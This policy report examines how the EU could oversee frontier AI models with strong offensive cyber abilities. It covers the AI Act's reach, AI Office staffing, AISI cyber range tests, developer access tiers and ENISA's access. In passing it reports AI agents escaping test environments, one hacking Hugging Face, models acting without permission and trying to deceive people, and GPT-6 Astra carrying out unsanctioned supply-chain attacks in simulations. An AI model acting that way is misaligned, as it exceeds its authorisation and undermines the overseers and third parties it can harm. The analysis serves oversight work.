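The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for large online platforms, suggests that enforcement of the AI Act may be slow. Christoph recounts that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers and then against several other platforms, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. The AI Act's powers can influence how developers prepare a model months ahead, but they are far too slow to stop an attack in progress.

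### Models that are not on the EU market

The Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for money or for free, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A developer can also do this without selling the model directly, for example by building it into a product or using it internally for work essential to a service for others.

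The main exemption is in Article 2(8), which covers "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before release, except testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) separately exempts models developed and used only for scientific research. Recital 97 (quoted in gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) adds that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used before release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities". The developer has to comply once it releases such a model.

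The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act offers some support for this broad reading. A developer must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can be long before release, and must assess risks that arise from development as well as from use.

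Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that a Commission official described a narrower policy to Euronews in October. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The official had in mind an OpenAI agent that escaped during a test last summer and hacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform with customers in the EU. The two positions are consistent only if a developer can have duties during training that the Commission will enforce later, after a release or an escape.

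Lawyers and scholars have argued against the Commission's reading. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks that nobody foresaw agents escaping from tests when the law was written, and that it is a stretch to say a company has put an escaped agent into service. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel makes a related point to Soares, that the Act is a law about products, so its main concepts assume a company has chosen to offer something for sale or use.

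The Commission's guidelines cannot settle this, because only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The Commission's position looks strong for a model that its developer later releases in the EU, since the company then has to account for how it assessed the risks, but weak for a model that never leaves the laboratory. A model that escapes falls in between, because it does real damage but the company did not supply it to anyone.

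Mythos Preview is an even harder case, because Anthropic did supply it to about 50 organisations. If one of them was in the EU and used the model for its own work, Anthropic arguably placed the model on the market, even if access was free. The launch partners were all American, although several have large operations in Europe.

The Act also covers cases in which "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", but CMS finds it unclear whether this applies when someone uses a model that is blocked for EU users to hack software in the EU. The clause is a weak basis for the systemic-risk duties anyway, because it is about AI systems and those duties fall on providers of models. CMS also thinks Anthropic could probably rely on the exemption for research and testing, because Project Glasswing does not seem to count as testing in real-world conditions. That reading may be too favourable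 to Anthropic, since its partners were using the model to find flaws in software that their customers were already running, which looks more like using a product than testing one.

The Commission could not yet enforce the rules in April, so nobody had to decide the matter then. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Anthropic had offered ENISA access by June. The US government had a more direct way to act against the company. According to Euronews (2026), it used export controls to have a Mythos-based model pulled over concerns about its cyber abilities.

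The legal uncertainty also gives developers a reason to withhold powerful models from European defenders. A developer that shares such a model with European hospitals and software makers probably brings it under the AI Act, but may avoid the Act and the AI Office by sharing it only with American companies. The Commission could reduce this incentive by explaining in advance how it will treat models that developers share only for defensive work.

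### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in the EU, says the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

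Reports differ on how many companies the Commission questioned about security. Borak writes that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and training. Euractiv reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including those that had not published the required summary of their training data. It says that only some developers of the most advanced models received the security questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the security request did not go to everyone because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some developers. She did not name the recipients.

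The Commission's security questions covered three subjects: how developers protect their models and the machines they run on, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. On the first subject, Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent "humans or AI" from stealing a model. In October she added that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

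The AI Office could learn from good answers to these questions whether a thief could steal a model like Mythos Preview, and whether its developer would notice a customer using it to attack a hospital. It would learn less about how well the model can hack, and would have to find that out from the developer's test results or its own evaluation.

A request for information also does not mean a company has broken the law. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, said the Commission's separate requests about training data were a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. The same is probably true of the security requests. By October, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further security requests about the summer's incidents, after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

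### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The published staff numbers differ mostly because they count different things. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people, the same figure that a coalition of safety groups had given for the safety unit in April. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity. A Commission official then gave Soares the most detailed count at the end of July: 145 people in six teams, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance.

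The safety unit has about 40 people. The differences between 36, 38 and "over 40" could come from vacancies or different ways of counting staff. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, which is close to the size of the compliance team alone. About 72 people across both teams do the work that matters most here.

The safety unit's 38 people are enough to send requests and read the answers, but probably not to examine several frontier models in depth at the same time. Soares names eight large developers in describing who did and did not sign the Code. If the unit divided its staff evenly among them, each developer would get fewer than five people, who would also have to cover biological weapons, loss of control and manipulation. The AI Office can draw on the Scientific Panel and outside experts, but Christoph warns that few independent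 evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's budget for 2027. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, thinks the legal powers are enough and wants the Commission to give the office the money, expertise and political backing to use them.

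Until the office has more staff, it has to set priorities. Touzet wants it to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and suggests cyber risks as a possible starting point. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Euronews that the Commission should not devote its enforcement resources only to cyber offence and loss of control, because the Act also protects fundamental rights. Her concern is fair, but only a few companies can build models that find zero-days on a large scale, so the office could examine them closely and still have enough staff for its other work.

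The AI Office will need the developers' cooperation as well as its own staff. In March, one of its officials complained that larger developers had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Developers now risk fines if they withhold information, but fining American companies can provoke the US government. When the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences.

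Developers also replace their models quickly. Pandit points out that a company under investigation can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut down and replaced the model. Only eight months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and AISI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, so a slow evaluation could end with findings about a model that few people still use. The AI Office may get more from examining how a company tests its models, protects their weights and watches for misuse, because those practices usually carry over from one model to the next.

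## How can the EU find out what a model can do before release?

The AI Office can demand access to a model, but it also needs people who can test it. In its Action Plan, the European Commission admits that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. One is the UK's AI Security Institute, whose results from this year show how such testing works and how quickly a test can become too easy.

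### How a cyber evaluation works

The simplest tests are single tasks in which testers hide a code word where only a successful attack could reach it. The model passes if it returns the word. AISI sorts its tasks into four levels of difficulty. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time.

Testers can also measure a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with an 80% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, the limit was 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate is rough, because the institute timed people on a little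 over a third of the tasks and had six tasks that take a person eight hours or more.

A real attack involves many such tasks in a row, and a model that is good at each of them can still fail to complete the whole sequence. Testers therefore also have models attack simulated networks, called cyber ranges. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI records how many steps each model completes, so it can compare models even if none of them finishes.

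A model can fail at a task on one attempt and succeed on the next, so a few tests can miss a dangerous capability. Suppose a model can break into a simulated hospital network in 30% of its attempts. A single attempt will probably fail. The chance that every attempt fails is about 34% with three attempts and 3% with ten. A regulator that pays for too few runs may therefore declare a model harmless when a criminal could keep trying until it succeeds. To limit the cost of repeated testing, the AI Security Institute has released a tool that adds runs where a result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise enough.

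Testers also limit the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that a model may read and write on each attempt. The institute allows 2.5 million tokens on single tasks, which makes models from different years comparable but understates what the newest can do. On ranges it has allowed 100 million, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. A failed test therefore means that the model could not do the job within the token limit, and a foreign intelligence service may be able to use more tokens.

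Testers can leave the model's safeguards on or turn them off. The EU needs tests with them off, to learn what the model could do for someone who steals it or finds a way around its refusals, and tests with them on, to learn what an ordinary customer could get from it. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test where people or programs try to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at that rate, if each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried eight would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky.

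Most ranges so far have had no defenders. In AISI's early ranges, a model could set off repeated alarms without consequence. A good security team at a hospital might cut it off within minutes.

### The UK institute's results

*How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) reports that AISI published its first Mythos Preview results within six days of Anthropic's announcement. The table shows AISI's cyber range results since then. The safeguards were off in the December tests, and no human defenders were present in any of them.

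| Results published | Model | Range | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
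| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The second version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often as the first. With ten runs each, some of that difference could be luck, but the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems and that no model had finished before. An evaluation therefore applies only to the version tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the older version's score, which Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes as a sign that the gains are not limited to one family of models.

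AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The US security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted route for attackers, and it followed many practices that security experts recommend.

GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to break in, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A fault in the test equipment cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its twelve successes in twelve runs leave little doubt that it usually succeeds, though they don't prove that it always will, since a model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty.

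GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Even so, the results point to a big improvement within a few months. AISI also saw the two Astra models form hypotheses about the network, run experiments and build their own tools in its ranges, whereas earlier models had mainly applied known techniques.

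GPT-6 Astra did less well on a different set of tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private model-evaluation company Irregular, describes one suite in which models look for zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none of the "elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17% of the easy, medium and hard challenges. GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human ratings of difficulty are a poor guide to what a model will find difficult. The EU would benefit from using several testers with different methods.

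### What a pass says about a real network

The Zero Energy result shows that a model can break into a small, well-protected network without human help if nobody is watching the network. But a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to test gaining a foothold separately from the rest of the attack.

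*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further limits of the test. The range had automated protection but no security team, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' stronger security features because it did not work properly in the simulation. The systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The models only had to gain control of one part of the network. They did not have to stay hidden, steal large amounts of data or shut anything down, so the test cannot show whether they could do these things in a real hospital.

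Some of the differences make a real hospital easier to attack than Zero Energy. The simulated company had no old equipment and no staff who might click on a harmful link, while the hospital may have both. A larger network is harder to navigate but offers more ways in. AISI also did not measure how much the models help a human attacker, although criminals would probably guide a model when it got stuck. It describes its results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

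For now, attackers seem to be doing damage with much less than the strongest model. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that by late September nobody had observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of patches. The NCSC then saw a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. None of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, and many attackers relied on cheap open models. A range result for the strongest model is thus a poor measure of the attacks a hospital faces this month, and is more useful as a warning about the attacks it may face next year.

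### Who could run the tests for the EU?

The AI Office could do the testing itself, but its safety unit is small and cannot easily hire more qualified people. Farrell, who works on EU policy at the think tank Pour Demain, explains that the UK got around this problem by paying technical experts double the normal civil service salary, which it does by counting the cost as research spending, and by hiring them through a faster procedure. The AI Office offers its technology specialists contracts that are renewed yearly for at most six years. In April 2026 it still had no lead scientific adviser, although it had advertised the post in late 2024.

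Salaries are only part of the cost. AISI worked on Zero Energy for five months, and the next models passed the test at the first attempt, so an office that builds its own ranges has to keep building new ones. The AI Office will probably do better to employ a few people who can check other testers' work and run small tests themselves, and to pay others to do the rest.

The EU can hire outside evaluators. According to Farrell, the Commission had announced a €9 million tender for this by April 2026. The Code of Practice also requires its signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. "Independent" needs a definition, because an evaluator that hopes for another contract from the same developer has a reason to go easy on it. In the Action Plan, the Commission promises to propose criteria for evaluators under the Code and to clarify what qualifications they need. It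 would be sensible for the criteria to cover technical skill, who pays the evaluator, and how securely it can store a dangerous model.

The plan's larger proposal is an EU capacity to evaluate models, due in 2027. The Commission will invite organisations to apply to set it up. It must cover cybersecurity and could also cover other risks, such as biological weapons. Its staff would test what a model can do and whether the developer's safeguards work, and would warn the EU when they find a new danger. Developers could use its evaluations to support their compliance with the AI Act, but it would not certify models, so a good result would not count as official approval.

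The EU is also planning a testing platform, which has a different purpose despite its similar name. ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are to run it for organisations that want to use AI to defend themselves. A hospital, for example, could use a simulated network (a cyber range) to test, without putting patients at risk, whether a model can spot an intruder in network traffic records or whether its patches break anything. The Commission wants to adapt existing ranges where it can, and to ask companies to contribute theirs. ENISA would decide who can take part and would combine the results.

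The platform does not test whether criminals could misuse a model, so a model could do well on it and still be dangerous. The platform also would not give anyone access to a model that its developer is holding back. Participants have to arrange their own access, use their own tools and pay their own costs, which will suit a large bank better than a small hospital.

The Commission set the last quarter of 2026 as the target for the platform. The evaluation capacity comes later, so for models released before 2027 the EU has to rely on the AI Office, contractors, developers and testers abroad.

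### Would developers be as open with a regulator?

The UK's AISI depends on developers' goodwill, but in April it had better access to Mythos Preview than the AI Office did. Part of the reason may be that AISI had more experts, who could start at once, and could draw on the NCSC's knowledge. Developers also benefit from AISI's testing. For example, its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models as "Critical", which makes that rating more credible to outsiders.

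AISI also has no power to fine anyone. If OpenAI tells AISI about a weak safeguard, it gets advice on how to fix it, whereas telling the AI Office may mean giving evidence to the body that can punish it. A cautious company lawyer will therefore be more wary of talking to the AI Office, even if the engineers would be happy to talk to both.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) appears willing to publish results that embarrass the developers who give it access. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release, and *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets it had no permission to touch, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The weakness of the UK arrangement is that a developer could end it after a report like that, and AISI could not stop them.

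The AI Office can insist on access to a model, but this does not guarantee that the developer will be forthcoming. Testers need to know which instructions and tools bring out the model's full abilities. Employees who want to protect their company can answer every question truthfully without volunteering that information. They may also not mention that a stronger version is nearly ready. Anthropic gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview, which led AISI to change its estimate of the model's abilities.

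The EU could get some of the benefits of both approaches by keeping the testers separate from the officials who impose fines. The planned evaluation capacity allows this only partly, because signatories of the Code must send the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators along with their own report on the model. The same rule should cover reports by the UK institute, so a signatory that sells its model in the EU cannot keep bad results from the AI Office by choosing a British tester. The signatory can still choose which testers to help, and the Commission could make that choice easier by stating that it will be lenient about problems a developer reveals and fixes during testing.

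### Tying results to safeguards

Test results are only useful if someone acts on them, and a company with a launch date has an incentive to play down a worrying result. The usual remedy is a capability threshold, which means the developer or regulator decides in advance that a model with a certain ability must have a certain safeguard.

OpenAI's "Critical" level is such a threshold. After early tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached this level, and strengthened the safeguards without waiting for proof. This is a sensible rule because it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI tightened the safeguards again and limited the version with fewer refusals to a smaller group of approved security users.

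Because signatories of the Code set their own thresholds, two companies can treat equally dangerous models differently. The EU could add a common threshold. For example, if a model with its safeguards off breaks into a well-defended test network in at least five of ten attempts, its developer would have to check users' identities before giving them access to the model's full cyber abilities.

If the EU had applied this rule to The Last Ones, the first version of Mythos Preview would not have triggered it, with three successes, but the second would have, with six. A threshold of one success would have covered both. That threshold better reflects the threat, because attackers need to get in only once, but it would also restrict more of the models that the company in Ghent uses to check its own code. The rule would also have to set the token budget, or a developer could stay under the threshold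 by ending each attempt early.

The Commission could probably introduce this without a new law by announcing in advance which results it would treat as the "serious and substantiated concern" that lets it order a developer to reduce a risk. It would still have to consider each case, and a developer could challenge the finding in court. Farrell wants the EU to go further and require authorisation for the most capable models before they reach the market, as it does for medicines and aircraft.

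### Does testing come too late?

Evaluations can come too late, which is a serious objection to relying on them. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI published its safety report on 17 November, and the public learned of the Zero Energy results on 1 December. A tester who finds a problem four days before launch leaves the developer little time to fix it, and hospitals learned of this problem only after the model's release.

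Tests also become less useful as models improve. By May the best models were completing nearly all of AISI's longest single tasks, even on the small token budget, so AISI could no longer use those tasks to tell which model was stronger. AISI expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did, and Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised AISI.

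Models can also do harm during testing. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. RANE (2026) reports that in one of AISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted without permission and tried to deceive real people. For its September study of GPT-6 Astra, AISI therefore had other AI models simulate the whole environment, so that nothing the model did could reach a real system. It announced further security changes in October and said some work remained. The EU's evaluation capacity would need similar protection before its first test.

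The EU could reduce the delay, much of which comes from how people use evaluations. Testers can start during training and repeat the tests with each important version, which would give a developer months to prepare safeguards. They can also keep harder ranges in reserve, including some with active defenders. A range that every model fails does little to show which one is more dangerous. Zero Energy was worth its builders' five months because GPT-5.6 Sol failed it and both Astra models passed, so AISI could tell that something important had changed between July and November.

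The results can also help people who will never use the model. On the day AISI published them, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Criminals could not yet download anything as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones, a shorter gap than ENISA's forecast that month implied. If that estimate still holds, open-weight models will match Astra some time between March and June 2027, and a hospital has until then to isolate its old scanner.

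## Who should get access to the strongest models, and on what terms?

Software makers, national response teams and the firms that look after other organisations' computers should get access first, because each of them can protect many others. A small hospital would gain more from their access than from an account of its own. Far fewer people should be allowed to use a model's full ability to write exploits, and they should face stricter checks. Developers now decide who gets access, although in June 2026 the US government overruled one of them in a single evening.

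### How developers control access

Suppose the company in Ghent has found the broken check in its file-transfer program and wants a restricted model to write an exploit, to see how serious the flaw is. The company first has to prove its identity. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a business gives its legal name, address and registration number. An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. These checks keep out people who cannot risk giving their names, but the developer learns little about what an applicant will do with the model.

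The developer then puts the applicant in a tier, which determines what the model will help with. Screening software, usually called a classifier, blocks other requests, so two users can get different answers to the same request. In OpenAI's demonstration with GPT-5.5, the ordinary version refused to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw and suggested safer help, such as a program that checks whether a server has the flaw. For a verified user, the model built a vulnerable test server and an exploit to try on it. The same exploit could break into a stranger's server, so the developer has to judge the user as well as the request.

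Some uses remain off limits to everyone. Anthropic's list includes extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic also warns approved users that its screening will sometimes block work they are allowed to do.

An attacker can split an attack into requests that each look harmless, so developers also keep records and look for patterns. With a few exceptions, Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it retain their data, and people review requests that its automated systems flag. This is awkward for a hospital, whose network records may contain patients' names. Anthropic is working on a system that would let organisations keep the data on cloud servers they control. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees a breach of its policies.

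Checking users does not help much if a thief can take over an approved account. Programs often log in to a model with an API key, which works like a password. Anthropic makes organisations replace these keys at least every seven days. That is still a long time for a thief to have one, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over AISI's Zero Energy network in less than a day. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys even in its lowest tier, and will require a login method that resists phishing. OpenAI also requires stronger account security from users of its most permissive models, according to SecurityBrief UK.

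### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer

Anthropic picked the first members of Project Glasswing itself. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including France and Germany, the Free Press Journal reported. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic and, for most of them, could affect more than 100 million people. By that standard, few regional hospitals or small software companies would qualify.

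Access has since become wider and more orderly. In August Anthropic began to offer the cyber abilities of its newer model, Mythos 5, through security companies' products. It also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In October it opened three tiers of access to applicants, and it is moving existing Glasswing members to the highest one.

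OpenAI was vetting security researchers and organisations by June, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Its programme, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | What approved users may do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Respond to incidents, analyse malicious software, confirm that flaws are real | No default limit on the number of users |
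| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations that test security by attacking it | Write exploits and carry out authorised attacks | 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids | Carry out authorised attacks on critical infrastructure and study the most severe techniques | 25 users, and a review in which the US government takes part |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Review code, analyse malicious software, check patches | Normal refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra |
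| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Carry out advanced authorised tests and vulnerability research | Separate approval for the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber |

The companies differ most in what they give an ordinary defender. An independent researcher with Defense Access can use Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 with relaxed safeguards, but only for defensive tasks. OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra only for organisations with Daybreak Red. Someone with Daybreak Blue gets fewer refusals from less capable models, such as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI relies more than Anthropic on limiting which model a defender can use, and less on limiting the task. Its approach depends less on the classifier's accuracy, but many small defenders have to do without its best model.

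Anthropic and OpenAI also have different rules for client work. A security firm in Anthropic's programme can apply separately to use the model for customers. OpenAI lets approved users test systems they do not own if they have explicit permission, but it also describes Daybreak as for "internal use only" and bars its use in customer-facing work. A firm that tests hospitals' systems could reasonably be unsure whether it may use Daybreak for that work. OpenAI refers such firms to a separate partner programme.

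In July the European Commission complained that developers' criteria for access often lacked transparency. Anthropic has since largely addressed this by publishing lists of the evidence it wants for each tier. OpenAI's criteria are vaguer, and include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a large security company can demonstrate much more easily than a town hall.

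### How the EU got access

EU officials spent about five months trying to get one of Anthropic's Mythos models. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the EU access, which increased the pressure on Anthropic. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen that month to call for ENISA to get access to Mythos. A parliamentary committee also invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

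News of Anthropic's offer to ENISA came at the start of June. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, the EU had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards before ENISA could use the model, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access.

On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export control order covering Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the public, and Mythos 5, which it gave only to selected users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick way to sort users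 by nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls for doing so.

The order did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, that essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had exposed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Euronews (2026) reports that American security agencies said in June that Mythos had needed only a few hours to find exploitable flaws in highly sensitive US government systems. If that was the government's main concern, showing that the jailbreak was harmless would not have resolved it.

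On 26 June, the US government let some "trusted" organisations in the United States use Mythos 5, the stronger model, again before users elsewhere, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. It lifted the export controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports, and access began to return the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a "fragile truce".

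The export controls explain only a small part of ENISA's wait, though. They lasted 19 days, while about 100 days passed between Anthropic's offer and the Commission's confirmation on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Talks also continued in the meantime, with a meeting on 18 June, according to Leodex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls*. Much of the remaining delay may have come from arranging to use the model securely, which the EU could have started doing in April.

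ENISA may have had access to a Mythos model before September. Euronews reported on 7 July that the agency had gained restricted access through Project Glasswing. Either ENISA received the older Mythos Preview first, or the July article described an agreement as access. *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (Euronews, 2026) reports that ENISA got Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did. ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, so a long wait is avoidable when the developer is willing and the agency is ready.

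ENISA got the models for these tests by negotiating, and the Commission did not have to use its power to demand them, so The Next Web gives the AI Act too much credit when it presents the tests as an early example of the Act at work. The September announcement left out which version of Mythos 5 ENISA has and whether its safeguards are on, so it is unclear how much the tests can show about what someone who stole the model could do with it.

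### The planned Access Blueprint

The Commission has promised to make access less haphazard through its Access Blueprint, which it is writing with ENISA. The Record calls the blueprint the Action Plan's most significant measure. The Commission had apparently not published the text by early December, but the July plan sets out what it should contain.

The European Commission gives five examples of organisations that could qualify for access: EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity providers and researchers. The Blueprint is to set criteria for each and describe how to identify them. Surprisingly, the examples leave out software makers and the volunteers who maintain open-source programs, even though their repairs protect everyone who uses the software. The final text could still add them, and probably should put them near the top.

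The Blueprint will also contain security criteria to keep new users from creating "undue risk". If every applicant needs the security of a large bank, the hospitals that most need help will not qualify, but if the criteria require only a password, criminals will look for the member with the weakest password.

Developers would also tell the EU in advance about planned access programmes. With a few weeks' notice of Mythos Preview, ENISA could have prepared a secure place to use it before the announcement. Organisations with access would share what they learn, such as which instructions produce useful results and which kinds of finding are usually false alarms, but not details of unpatched flaws. This could save a small security team weeks of work.

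The last part is a contingency plan in case a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access. The Commission included it less than a week after the US export controls ended, but has not yet said what the EU would do.

The Blueprint will not bind developers, so Anthropic or OpenAI could ignore it, but they have some reason to follow it. The Code of Practice lists staged access as an example of a safety measure, and a developer that uses the Blueprint's criteria could cite them when it explains to the AI Office how it limits misuse. Developers would also save work if several of them could rely on a single European check of an applicant's identity and security.

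### Two applicants

Two invented applicants show how this might work. Since the Commission's detailed criteria are not out, Anthropic's current ones can stand in for them.

The first is a regional group of four hospitals with a security team of six. It counts as an operator of critical infrastructure, and the national authority that supervises it under NIS2 could confirm this in a day. Under Anthropic's rules, it would apply for Defense Access, describe what its team does, and attest that it uses a second login step and changes its keys every week. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Anthropic sets no default limit on users, so the whole team could use the model.

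The team could then use it to examine suspicious files, investigate an intrusion or check whether a reported flaw affects the hospitals' systems. The team could do some of this with a generally available model, which Anthropic considers enough for reviewing code, patching known flaws and sorting security alerts. It would have to keep patients' data out of its requests or confirm that it may lawfully send that data to an American company. The team still could not repair the file-transfer program from Ghent.

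If the hospitals want someone to attack their network as a criminal would, Defense Access is not enough. An organisation with its own attack team can apply for Red Team Access, but it has to name the team and its leader, carry out background checks, and provide evidence such as professional certificates or an earlier test report. The hospital group has no such team, and in that case Anthropic advises that the outside testing firm apply.

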